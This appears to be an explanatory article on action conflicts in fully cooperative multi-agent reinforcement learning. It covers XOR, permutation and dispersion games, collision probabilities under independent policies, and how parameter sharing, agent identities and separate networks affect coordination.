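# Action conflicts in fully cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

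## Tasks in which cooperating agents must choose differently

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. In some tasks, they get the best result only by doing different things. For example, two robots are in a room with two targets. The team finishes when a robot stands on each target, and it earns more the sooner it finishes. Target A is slightly closer to both robots than target B, so both head for A. One of the trips is wasted, and B stays unoccupied.

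The robots' interests don't conflict, since both receive the same reward and neither earns extra by arriving at A first. They fail because each chose without knowing the other's choice, and they happened to choose the same action. This is an action conflict, in which two or more agents choose the same action in a task whose maximal reward requires different ones.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2022) used a larger version of the robot task as their test case in *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed seven to ten agents and as many targets at random in a square with 15-metre sides. At every step, each agent picks a target and moves one metre towards it. The team succeeds if the agents each reach a different target within 30 steps. Agents can recover from an early conflict by picking different targets at a later step, though they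 lose time. If two agents keep picking the same target, the team fails.

### Agents, policies and training

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines the basic terms, which come from game theory and reinforcement learning, roughly as follows. An agent is whatever selects the actions, here the program that steers one robot. The state is the situation in which the agents act, here the positions of the robots and targets. All agents choose at the same time, and the list of their choices is the joint action. Two robots choosing between targets A and B have four joint actions: (A, A), (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B). In a common-reward game, every agent receives the same number, the team reward, for a given joint action.

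An agent's rule for choosing is its policy. A stochastic policy gives each available action a probability, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the agent draws its action accordingly. Policies are independent if the agents draw separately. The probability of a joint action is then the product of the agents' own probabilities:

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

If both robots have the policy just described, both draw A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Under greedy execution, an agent takes its most probable or highest-valued action instead of drawing one at random, so both robots would go to A every time.

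Parameter sharing, a common training practice that affects action conflicts, means that all agents use the same learned network. This reduces the number of parameters, and Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most multi-agent methods that adjust policies directly had adopted it by then. However, two agents with the same network and the same input have the same action probabilities.

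The other practice is centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm may use information about all the agents while they learn, but afterwards each agent acts on its own information. A central controller that picked the whole joint action could avoid accidentally sending two robots to one target. Albrecht and colleagues explain that such a controller is often impractical because the number of joint actions typically grows exponentially with the number of agents, and because separate machines, such as cars on a road, can hardly send all their sensor data to one place in real time. Action conflicts are therefore largely a result of decentralised execution.

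### The 2022 definition of a decision conflict

Jin and colleagues gave the problem a formal definition, under the name "decision conflict". They consider fully cooperative tasks in which each agent has a stochastic policy over a finite list of actions, and in which a conflict "emerges when two agents choose the same action". They then write the condition for agents $i$ and $j$ as

$$\arg\max_{c}\, \pi_i(c \mid s) = \arg\max_{c}\, \pi_j(c \mid s),$$

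where $c$ runs over the available actions, and add that the agents then miss the maximal reward.

The sentence and the formula define conflict differently. The sentence refers to the action an agent chooses, which is sampled under a stochastic policy, while the formula compares the agents' most probable actions, which are fixed before sampling. Suppose both robots choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. By the formula they are in conflict, and they choose the same target 52% of the time. If we swap the second robot's probabilities, by the formula they are no longer in conflict, yet they still choose the same target 48% of the time. A small change in how often the robots collide is therefore enough to change the formula's result. If an agent gives all actions the same probability, it has no single most probable action to compare.

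The formula and the wording agree under greedy execution, except when there are ties, which probably explains why the difference between them caused no problems in the paper. The agents there draw their actions at random during training, but in execution the baseline agent takes the target with the highest value, which is also its most probable one. The formula therefore suits a trained team better than a team that is still learning. For a team that draws its actions at random, the wording works better because it defines a conflict as chosen actions that coincide, whatever their probabilities.

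### The XOR game and the permutation game

Without the room and the distances, the robot task becomes a game that Fu and colleagues call the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents each choose once, at the same time, between actions 1 and 2. The table gives the team reward.

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 1 | 0 |

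The two best joint actions are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so whether action 1 is a good choice for agent 1 depends on what agent 2 does. If agent 1 plays its part of (1, 2) while agent 2 plays its part of (2, 1), both choose action 1 and the reward is 0, even though each agent followed an optimal plan.

Independent agents also cannot mix the two plans without losing reward. If both agents randomize independently between actions 1 and 2, all four joint actions have a positive probability, and two of them give no reward. If only one agent randomizes, it sometimes matches the other's action. Independent policies therefore reach an expected reward of 1 only if both agents act deterministically and choose opposite actions. Two agents that saw the same coin toss could alternate between the plans, but as Fu and colleagues point out, a product of separate policies can represent only one of them.

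The XOR game also shows a weakness in how people state the goal of such tasks. Jin and colleagues ask for policies such that no agent could do better by changing only its own, which is a Nash equilibrium. Two agents that each toss a fair coin in the XOR game satisfy this condition. Whatever agent 1 does, agent 2 matches it half the time, so agent 1 cannot raise the expected reward above one half by itself. The team can do better only if both agents change their policies at once.

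The permutation game extends the XOR game to $n$ agents with $n$ actions each. Fu and colleagues define its reward as

$$r(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (a_1, \dots, a_n) \text{ is a permutation of } 1, \dots, n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The team receives a reward of 1 if exactly one agent takes each action. The first agent can take any of $n$ actions, the second any of the remaining $n-1$, and so on until the last agent has only one action left. Therefore, $n!$ joint actions earn the reward.

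| Agents and actions | Joint actions ($n^n$) | Joint actions with reward 1 ($n!$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 4 | 256 | 24 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 |

Ten agents have more than three and a half million optimal plans, but little room for error. Once nine agents have taken nine different actions, only one action works for the tenth. If one agent departs from an agreed plan by switching to a different action from another optimal plan, it takes the same action as a teammate. The agents therefore all have to settle on the same plan out of $n!$.

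The reward doesn't help the agents choose among equally good plans, because renumbering the agents or the actions leaves the game unchanged. Something other than the reward has to lead the team to one plan, such as random differences between the agents' networks at the start of training, or a number that each agent receives as an input. Making otherwise identical agents behave differently is called symmetry breaking.

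Agents may also need to behave differently over several steps, not just in a single move. In Bridge, a grid-world task by Fu and colleagues, two agents start at opposite corners and must swap places across a bridge that they cannot cross at the same time. If both enter, they block each other. One agent must cross while the other waits, and either order is optimal.

### Dispersion games

Both games are dispersion games, a family two decades older than most of the deep-learning work on the subject. In a dispersion game, the agents do best when they spread over the actions as evenly as possible. *Dispersion Games* (Grenager, Powers and Shoham, 2002) generalised the two-agent anti-coordination game, which has the same payoff table as the XOR game, to any number of agents $n$ and actions $k$. Part of the motivation came from robot soccer, where players have to divide the team's roles among themselves.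 Another example is load balancing, where users of one organisation get the most done if they spread over its servers.

"As evenly as possible" needs a definition, since with more agents than actions some sharing is unavoidable. Grenager and colleagues call an outcome maximally dispersed if no agent could move to an action and find fewer other agents there than it has beside it now. With at least as many actions as agents, this means that every agent is alone on its action. With three agents and two actions, it means a split of two and one. The number of such outcomes is

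$$\frac{n!\,\binom{k}{n \bmod k}}{\lceil n/k \rceil^{\,n \bmod k}\,\left(\lfloor n/k \rfloor !\right)^{k}},$$

which comes to 6 for three agents with two actions and reduces to $n!$ when $n = k$. Spare actions make the task easier, because a larger share of the joint actions is then free of collisions. With fewer actions than agents, two agents on the same action need not be a mistake at all, and the notion of an action conflict no longer applies as it stands.

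The paper distinguishes weak and strong common-interest dispersion games. In a weak dispersion game, every best outcome is maximally dispersed, but the other outcomes can be ranked in any order. In a strong one, the team also prefers any more dispersed outcome to a less dispersed one. The XOR game is strong, but the permutation game with three or more agents is only weak. For example, four agents that occupy three of the four actions earn 0, the same as four agents that all choose one action. In real tasks, a team that serves three of four targets has usually done better than a team that serves one, and a reward that reflects this difference lets the agents learn from partial progress.

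Real tasks are also less symmetric. Grenager and colleagues imagine Alice, Bob and Charlie founding a company and dividing the posts of CEO, COO and CFO, with pay that depends on how the group does. Bob would be a terrible CEO, so only the four of the six possible assignments that keep him out of that job remain attractive. The founders would even rather have Bob share the job with someone, and leave another post empty, than have him hold it alone. The game is weak rather than strong. The asymmetry rules out some plans but rarely leaves only one, and here the founders must still choose among four equally good ones.

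Much of the paper concerns learning rules for repeated play, including some in which agents that collide draw again.

### Conflicts of interest and tasks of agreement

In game theory, "conflict" often refers to rivalry, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, two agents lose 1 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This happens because the agents rank the outcomes differently. In the XOR game they cannot, because each outcome has a single payoff that both agents receive. Changing the incentives might therefore help the prisoners but not the two robots, whose incentives already coincide.

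Agents may need to spread out whether or not their interests are aligned. Grenager and colleagues mention users who each look for the emptiest server without regard for the others, and a man and his ex-wife who both prefer the better of two parties but would rather not meet. These are dispersion games with diverging interests. Learning in such settings is usually called *decentralized anti-coordination*. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014) draws the same distinction, since agents in the dispersion games of 2002 have no preference about which action they end up with or which dispersed outcome they reach. A task is fully cooperative if all agents rank every pair of joint actions the same way, in which case any collision is a failure of coordination.

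Tasks in which agents must choose the same action are harder to distinguish from action conflicts, because in both the agents' interests coincide and several joint actions are equally good. In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic example, two friends try to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Alpern and Reyniers (2002) reversed the example in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, where a group of New Yorkers wants to cover all the places where a visitor might first appear. Blume, DeJong and Maier (2005) studied the two kinds of task side by side in experiments in *Cognition in Spatial Dispersion Games*.

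With two agents and two actions, tasks that require different choices differ from tasks that require agreement only in their labels. Swapping the names of agent 2's actions turns the XOR game into a game of agreement. This equivalence does not hold for more agents, so methods for reaching agreement do not necessarily solve both kinds of task. If the labels shift by one place for each successive agent, the agents avoid collisions by all picking the same label, but this yields only $n$ of the $n!$ solutions, or 3 of 6 for three agents. The relabelling also requires each agent to know its place in the order, which already breaks the symmetry.

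Researchers still classify tasks by whether agents must choose alike or differently. Of the six tasks in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), two reward agents for gathering and the other four involve anti-coordination. In one of the four, Disperse, agents earn reward for being in thinly populated areas, but only if they stand still, because otherwise they could earn reward by moving at random.

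Whether agents must choose the same action or different ones strongly affects how well they learn. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two games, one rewarding identical actions and the other distinct actions. Identical behaviour fully solves the first game but is the worst possible starting point for the second. With 16 agents, a single shared network that received no information about which agent it was controlling earned the maximum average reward of 1.00 when actions had to match, but 0.06 when they had to differ. Separate networks earned 0.07 when actions had to match and 0.64 when they had to differ.

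## How often independent choices collide and what it costs

If two agents choose independently, the probability that they collide follows from their policies. Both take action $a$ with probability $\pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)$. They can only meet on one action at a time, so the probabilities for the separate actions add up:

$$P(\text{collision} \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s).$$

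Suppose two agents choose independently among three actions, with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). They both choose the first action with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the second with probability 0.12 and the third with probability 0.01, so they collide 43% of the time.

The sum is zero only if no action has a positive probability in both policies. If one agent spreads its probability evenly over $k$ actions, the sum is $1/k$ whatever the other agent does, so agents with more actions collide less often. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares two-player games that give a reward of 1 for choosing different actions with games that give the same reward for choosing matching ones. If players choose uniformly from ten actions, the average reward is 0.9 in the first kind of game and 0.1 in the second.

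The formula applies to one state at a time. Suppose two robots start each round side by side at a random place, and each always goes to the nearer of two targets. They collide in nearly every round. But over many rounds each robot goes to target A about half the time, so multiplying these frequencies would give a collision rate of only about half.

### Sampled and greedy conflicts

The table compares sampled and greedy collisions for two pairs of policies. The formula gives the sampled rates, assuming separate draws.

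| Policies | Collisions when sampled | Collisions under greedy execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 43% | 100% |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 49.98% | 0% |

Switching from sampling to greedy execution would hurt the first team, whose agents favour the same action, and help the second, whose agents favour different actions by a margin of only 0.02.

A conflict rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the execution rule. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of single agents, makes the same point about test scores. Sampling evaluates the policy that training produced, while always taking the most probable action evaluates a different, deterministic policy. The two coincide only if the probabilities are sharply peaked. The study also warns that evaluation code labeled deterministic can still sample at every step.

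*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as a case where each agent acts greedily, taking the action it estimates to have the highest value, but the agents' actions are incompatible. Greedy agents without memory repeat such a failure whenever they receive the same observations, while agents that sample their actions sometimes escape it by chance.

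### Larger teams

Now let $n$ agents choose independently and uniformly among $n$ actions, roughly as they might before training has taught them any preference. All $n^n$ joint actions are then equally likely, and $n!$ of them are free of collisions, so the agents all choose differently with probability $n!/n^n$. The last column of the table gives the share of actions that at least one agent takes, which affects how harmful collisions are.

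| Agents and actions | Probability that all differ | Average share of actions in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 65% |
| 16 | 0.0001% | 64% |

Ten agents choosing independently and uniformly among ten actions avoid all collisions about once in 2,756 attempts. Adding one agent and one action to a team of two or more cuts this probability by more than half. Any given pair among the ten agents collides only 10% of the time, but there are 45 pairs, so on average 4.5 of them collide (three agents on one action count as three pairs). Spare actions help slowly. Ten agents need 69 actions before they are more likely than not to all choose differently.

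These figures describe a single blind choice. They don't predict success in Jin and colleagues' navigation task, where agents see each other's positions and choose again at every step.

Other tasks need a fixed number of agents to choose the same action. For example, exactly two of five drones may need to ascend to the altitude for relaying messages. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Action-Graph Policies* that if each drone ascends independently with the same probability $p$, the team succeeds at most 34.56% of the time, when $p = 2/5$. This limit applies only to identical policies, although the paper presents it as a limit on independent policies. Drones with independent policies always succeed if two particular drones always ascend and the other three never do.

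The limit matters more when the agents that should act change from round to round. In one of the paper's experiments, six agents each receive a private random number, and the two with the highest numbers should act. With identical independent policies, the agents can succeed at most 32.9% of the time. The existing methods that Gupta and colleagues tested succeeded between 23% and 45% of the time. The method that reached 45% lets agents exchange messages before they act, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

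### Three ways to price a collision

How much agents lose to these collisions depends on the reward function. Under the all-or-nothing reward of the permutation game, ten agents that choose uniformly and independently among ten equally valuable targets earn 0.04% of the maximum on average.

If the team instead earns a tenth of the maximum for every target that at least one agent picks, it earns about 65% of the maximum on average. A given target stays empty only if all ten agents pick something else, which happens with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the agents cover about 6.5 targets on average.

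When agents choose at random among as many targets as there are agents, the share of targets covered hardly depends on the size of the team. *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem in Some Uniform Learning Strategy Limits* (2009) shows this for customers choosing among restaurants, where the share of restaurants with at least one customer approaches $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as the numbers grow. Uncoordinated teams also do fairly well when targets differ in value. According to *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018), the best strategy that all searchers can share covers a constant fraction of the value that full coordination would.

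Agents can therefore earn a fairly high score without coordinating at all. When Tessera and colleagues tested 16 agents that had to choose different actions, the separate networks earned 0.64, the same as the share of actions that 16 agents would cover by choosing at random. The shared network earned 0.06, or about one in 16, as if all the agents had taken the same action. If the game's average reward equals the share of distinct actions, as seems likely from these scores, the separate networks did no better than chance.

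Under a third kind of rule, the loser of a conflict merely waits. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses such a rule in a simulated task-allocation problem. If several agents select the same task, the closest one keeps it, and the others idle for one step and then choose again among the unclaimed tasks.

Suppose ten agents face ten tasks under this rule, and those still without a task always choose uniformly among the free ones. The average number of steps until every agent has a task is

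$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10} \approx 2.9,$$

compared with one step for a coordinated team. Together the ten agents lose about 4.7 steps of work, or half a step each. This calculation leaves out travel time and the possibility that a task goes to an agent that is badly placed for it.

The next table compares the three rules, both for uniform choice and for a team that has made a single mistake.

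| Rule | Ten agents choose uniformly | One pair collides, the other eight agents are alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All or nothing | 0.04% of the maximum | 0 |
| Reward per target | 65% of the maximum | 90% of the maximum |
| Loser waits one step | all ten have a target after 2.9 steps on average | all ten have a target after 2 steps |

A lost step matters little in the simulation by Cardei and colleagues because an agent loses only 1 in reward for each step in which it finishes nothing. Finishing a task earns a base reward of 30 at the start of an episode, and this falls by 0.5 every ten steps. When the researchers retrained three methods with an added penalty for losing a conflict, conflict rates fell by 3.8% to 22.4%, but the reward from tasks changed by less than 0.4%.

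Waiting causes only a short delay if one agent gets to move, but not if every agent stays put. In *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for finding paths across a grid, agents that try to enter the same cell all stay where they are, although a setting lets one of them move. The warehouse task in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives one agent priority. If no agent moves, greedy agents that have no memory and observe no change will try to enter the same cell again at the next step, and can block each other until the episode ends.

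The reward lost when agents' choices collide can also depend on distance. In Simple Spread, a common test task that Gross and colleagues use, agents have to cover a set of landmarks, and the team loses reward in proportion to the distance between each landmark and its closest agent. If two agents stand on one landmark and leave another vacant, the team loses little reward when the landmarks are close together and much more when they are far apart.

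### Exploration after the team has divided the actions

Agents can also collide after their team has found a good division, because during training they usually keep taking some random actions to look for better ones. Under the common rule that Gupta and colleagues use, an agent takes its highest-valued action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all its actions, including the highest-valued one.

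Suppose ten agents have divided ten actions perfectly and each explores independently with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A random draw returns an agent's own action one time in ten, so each agent departs from the division with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. All ten keep to it with probability

$$(1 - 0.045)^{10} = 0.955^{10} \approx 0.63.$$

In the other 37% of steps, at least one agent switches from its own action, almost always to a teammate's. Two agents could swap actions by chance and still earn the full reward, but such rearrangements add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the 63%. If exploring agents never drew their own action, the 63% would fall to 60%.

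The loss from exploration also depends on the reward rule. With an all-or-nothing reward, the team earns about 63% of the maximum while it explores. With a reward per target, it earns almost 96%, since an exploring agent usually leaves only one target empty. The loss disappears in both cases when the agents act greedily, so training scores can understate what the team has learned.

Exploration also distorts the rewards the agents learn from. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an agent that keeps to its own action still receives 0 in about 34% of steps because at least one of the other nine has changed its action. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term global exploration for the probability that at least one of $n$ agents explores, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For the ten agents, this is 40%. According to the paper, such exploration adds noise to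 the agents' value estimates and, where it leads to penalties, can push the team towards a worse joint policy.

An exploration rate that works for a small team can be too high for a large one. With 100 agents and 100 actions, a rate of 5% would leave the division intact in only 0.6% of steps. To keep it intact in 95% of steps, each agent could explore at a rate of about 0.6% in a team of ten, or about 0.05% in a team of 100.

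## Identical policies, separate policies and agent identities

Agents that share a network have the same action probabilities whenever their inputs match, so they can then choose different actions only by chance. There is an upper limit on how often this can happen, and training cannot raise it.

For the XOR game, Fu and colleagues derive the limit in one line. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the shared policy takes action 1. The team earns the reward if agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2, or the other way round. Each of these outcomes has probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so the expected reward is

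$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The best shared policy chooses each of the two actions with equal probability and receives half of the maximum team reward on average. A policy that favors one action receives less, and a deterministic policy receives none.

More generally, if both agents choose among $k$ actions with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, they collide with probability $\sum_a p_a^2$. This is at least $1/k$, because $\sum_a p_a^2 - 1/k = \sum_a (p_a - 1/k)^2 \ge 0$.

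In the permutation game, $n$ agents with a shared policy all choose different actions with probability $n!\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, where $p_i$ is the policy's probability of choosing action $i$. This probability is highest when the policy chooses uniformly, because a product of numbers that add up to 1 is largest when they are all equal. The maximum is $n!/n^n$.

### A game in which sharing costs exponentially more

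Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a game in which the limit on identical policies falls exponentially with the number of agents. An even number $n$ of agents each choose once between actions 0 and 1. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or vice versa. Every other joint action earns 0.

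Suppose all agents choose 0 with the same probability $\theta$. Each of the two winning joint actions contains $n/2$ zeros and $n/2$ ones, so the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} = 2\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right]^{n/2}.$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it equals $1/4$. The best shared policy therefore earns $2 \cdot (1/4)^{n/2} = 2/2^n$. The optimum is 1, which the team reaches if the first half of the agents always choose 0 and the others always choose 1. With two agents, the game is the XOR game, and the best shared policy again earns one half. With four agents, it earns 2/16, or 12.5% of the optimum. With ten, it earns 2/1024, or about 0.2%.

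The fall is so steep partly because the reward depends on which agents choose the same action. If the team earned 1 for any even split between the two actions, agents that each flipped a fair coin would succeed with probability $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$, which falls much more slowly as $n$ grows. The table gives the largest share of the optimum that a shared policy can earn in each game.

| Agents | Two prescribed halves | Any even split over two actions | Permutation game |
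| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 0.04% |

Kuba and colleagues also tested parameter sharing on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. Their training method produced worse policies when the agents shared parameters, and the difference was larger with six agents than with two. They present this as empirical support for their proposition, but it is weak evidence because the proposition concerns a single choice, whereas the body parts have different jobs and act over many steps.

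### Separate policies remove the limit

Agents with their own policies can carry out any division of the actions. Suppose the division assigns action $\sigma(i)$ to agent $i$. If each agent takes its assigned action with probability 1, the product of these probabilities is also 1, so the agents always take the joint action $(\sigma(1), \dots, \sigma(n))$ even though their policies are independent.

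This also works in tasks with many states, provided that all agents see the same state. For each state, the designer can pick one of the best joint actions and have each agent take its part. The product form therefore only prevents agents from alternating at random between several divisions, and doesn't by itself force them into conflicts.

When agents see different things, some conflicts are unavoidable even with separate policies. Suppose a fault limits robot 2 to target A in half of the rounds and target B in the other half, and only robot 2 knows which target it can reach. If robot 2 goes to that target, robot 1 collides with it half the time, whichever target robot 1 chooses. To avoid these collisions, robot 1 needs information about robot 2, not just a different policy.

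Training also doesn't always find a good division when one exists. Fu and colleagues show that separate policies can learn an optimal solution of the XOR game by gradient-based training. But separate networks in a larger team can end up no better than chance, as in the results with 16 agents.

### Where the differences between agents can come from

The most direct solution is to give every agent its own network. The designer must be able to train all the networks and make sure that each agent keeps its own. Each network also learns only from one agent's experience, while a shared network learns from every agent's. Fu and colleagues therefore expect that separate networks distinguish the agents more strongly but are harder to train.

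A method that needs fewer weights keeps the shared network and adds an agent number to its input. The number is usually a list with one entry per agent, in which the agent's own entry is 1 and all others are 0. In a policy network of the size used for Bridge, with 6 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 5 outputs, each additional agent adds 64 weights, compared with about 5,000 for another separate network. Numbering assumes that the agents receive distinct numbers before they start and that the network learns to use them.

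Agents can run the same network and still act differently if their observations already differ whenever they need to choose differently. Two robots at different places in a room, for example, can go to different targets. Designers can remove such differences by accident. In Bridge, each agent receives its own position, its goal and its teammate's position, but Fu and colleagues convert these so that both sides of the bridge look the same. With the original map coordinates, a shared network could have learned that the agent from the left corner crosses first.

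Agents can also follow a convention. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) divides solutions to coordination problems into communication, convention and learning. A convention restricts the agents to some of the joint actions they could take, as when everyone drives on the right. The designer can impose a convention, or the agents can develop one through repeated play.

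To avoid action conflicts, a convention must lead different agents to different actions. A fixed ordering of both agents and actions is enough. Each agent considers the best joint actions, written in the order of the agents, picks the one that comes first in dictionary order, and takes its own action from it. In the XOR game, (1, 2) comes before (2, 1), so agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2. In the permutation game, agent $i$ takes action $i$. If the convention ordered only the actions, all agents would take action 1.

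With a fixed ordering, agents can divide the actions without training, but they have to know which joint actions are best, use the same names for agents and actions, and know their own place in the order. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* applies the idea to tasks with many steps. If the agents know the long-term value of each joint action and coordinate on a best one in every state, they act optimally over the whole task.

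### Results in Bridge and StarCraft

Fu and colleagues compared shared, numbered and separate policies in Bridge, where two agents have to swap places across a narrow bridge. At each step, an agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from its goal. They also tested QMIX and QPLEX, which combine the agents' separate action values into one value for the team. The table gives the final reward over three training runs that differed only in random seed.

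| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared policy | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| Shared policy with agent number | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Separate policies | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| QMIX | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 | 1.30 |
| Best possible | −0.48 | |

Both numbered and separate policies reached the optimum in every run. The shared policy lost a third more reward than necessary. It didn't fail completely, probably because two agents with the same action probabilities eventually draw different actions. Their positions then differ, so their shared network receives a different input for each agent.

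There were only three runs, but the gap between the shared policy and the optimum is eight times the standard deviation. The two value-based methods did worse on average, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the way these methods combine the agents' values. The large standard deviation for QPLEX suggests that at least one run ended close to the optimum and another very far from it.

The researchers also compared the policies on ten maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the computer. Numbered policies won more often than shared ones on nine maps, but by less than four percentage points on four of them. The table shows the median share of battles won over six runs for the other six of the ten maps.

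| Map | Shared with number | Shared | Separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
| corridor | 100.0% | 92.6% | 82.2% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |

Separate networks did worse than numbered policies on all ten maps, and worse than unnumbered shared policies on seven. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the many parameters that separate networks have on maps with many agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because separate networks won 78.4% of battles with ten marines on 10m_vs_11m but only 11.4% with six units on 6h_vs_8z.

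The StarCraft results also provide little evidence about action conflicts. Units usually observe different things, and attacking the same enemy is often a good choice. Giving each unit an identifying number may help for reasons other than avoiding the same choices as other units.

In six short football scenarios, separate networks beat numbered policies by about 10 to 13 percentage points in three, came within a point of them in two, and trailed by about 6 points in corner kicks. But the players in these scenarios received individual rewards, so the tasks weren't fully cooperative in the strict sense.

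Fu and colleagues advised designers to always give the policy information about which agent it controls and to try separate networks when there are few agents.

### Why an agent number may not be enough

Later work has qualified this advice. Tessera and colleagues tested shared networks with and without agent numbers in their game that rewards distinct actions. If $k$ agents choose the same action, each receives $1/k$. The rewards for each chosen action add up to 1, so the average reward equals the share of actions chosen. With more than two agents, rewards can differ between agents, so the game isn't strictly a team task, but the average still measures how well they spread out.

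In the main version of the game, agents play ten rounds and see everyone's previous actions. The table also includes the average reward for choosing at random, calculated from the share of actions that random choices would cover.

| Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared with number | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
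| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The numbered network did better than the unnumbered one but worse than random choice at every team size. A score of 0.13 for 16 agents means they used only about two different actions among them. Separate networks clearly beat random choice only in teams of two and four.

Giving each agent an identifying number also hurt performance when all agents had to choose the same action. With 16 agents, it lowered the shared network's score from the maximum of 1.00 to 0.55. Always including these numbers may therefore make tasks that require agreement harder to learn.

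The agents' numbers were a strong enough signal on their own. In a single-round version of the game with nothing to observe, networks given these numbers stayed close to the optimum with up to 32 agents. In the repeated game, they did better when the researchers hid the previous actions and left only the number as input. Tessera and colleagues found that when one network processes both inputs, the changes that would help one agent specialise tend to work against those that would help another.

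HyperMARL processes the agent's identity and its observation separately. One network receives only the identity and produces the weights of that agent's policy network, which processes the observation. In a task where four agents have to collect different pieces of food, HyperMARL matched separate networks, which reached the optimum. Shared networks that received the identity and observation together did worse, even when the researchers enlarged them to the same number of parameters. HyperMARL's performance dropped when the weight-generating network also received the observation.

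In small teams, HyperMARL needs more parameters than either alternative. In its main variant, however, the number of parameters hardly grows between 4 and 1,024 agents, while separate networks need a full set for each agent. Other methods share only part of a network. Kaleidoscope (2024) learns which parts to switch off for each agent, and GradPS (2025) copies the units on which agents' training signals conflict and assigns the copies to different groups of agents.

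Removing agent numbers can also affect how steadily agents learn. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the errors in the agents' value estimates kept fluctuating after the researchers removed the numbers. The paper attributes this to random exploration by completely symmetric agents.

Separate networks have their own training problem when agents update their policies one after another, as in HAPPO, a method by Kuba and colleagues. Each agent accounts for the earlier agents' updates by reweighting the experience the team has already collected. For each agent that has already updated, the weight includes a factor equal to the new probability of that agent's action divided by the old one. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) constructed a game in which the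 average weight for the $m$-th agent is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, or about 19 for the tenth.

On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the resulting estimates reached about one million during training. Limiting the weights improved results in most of the environments tested. Separate policies therefore remove the limit on what the team can do, but they may become harder to train as the team grows.

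### Random ranks as temporary identities

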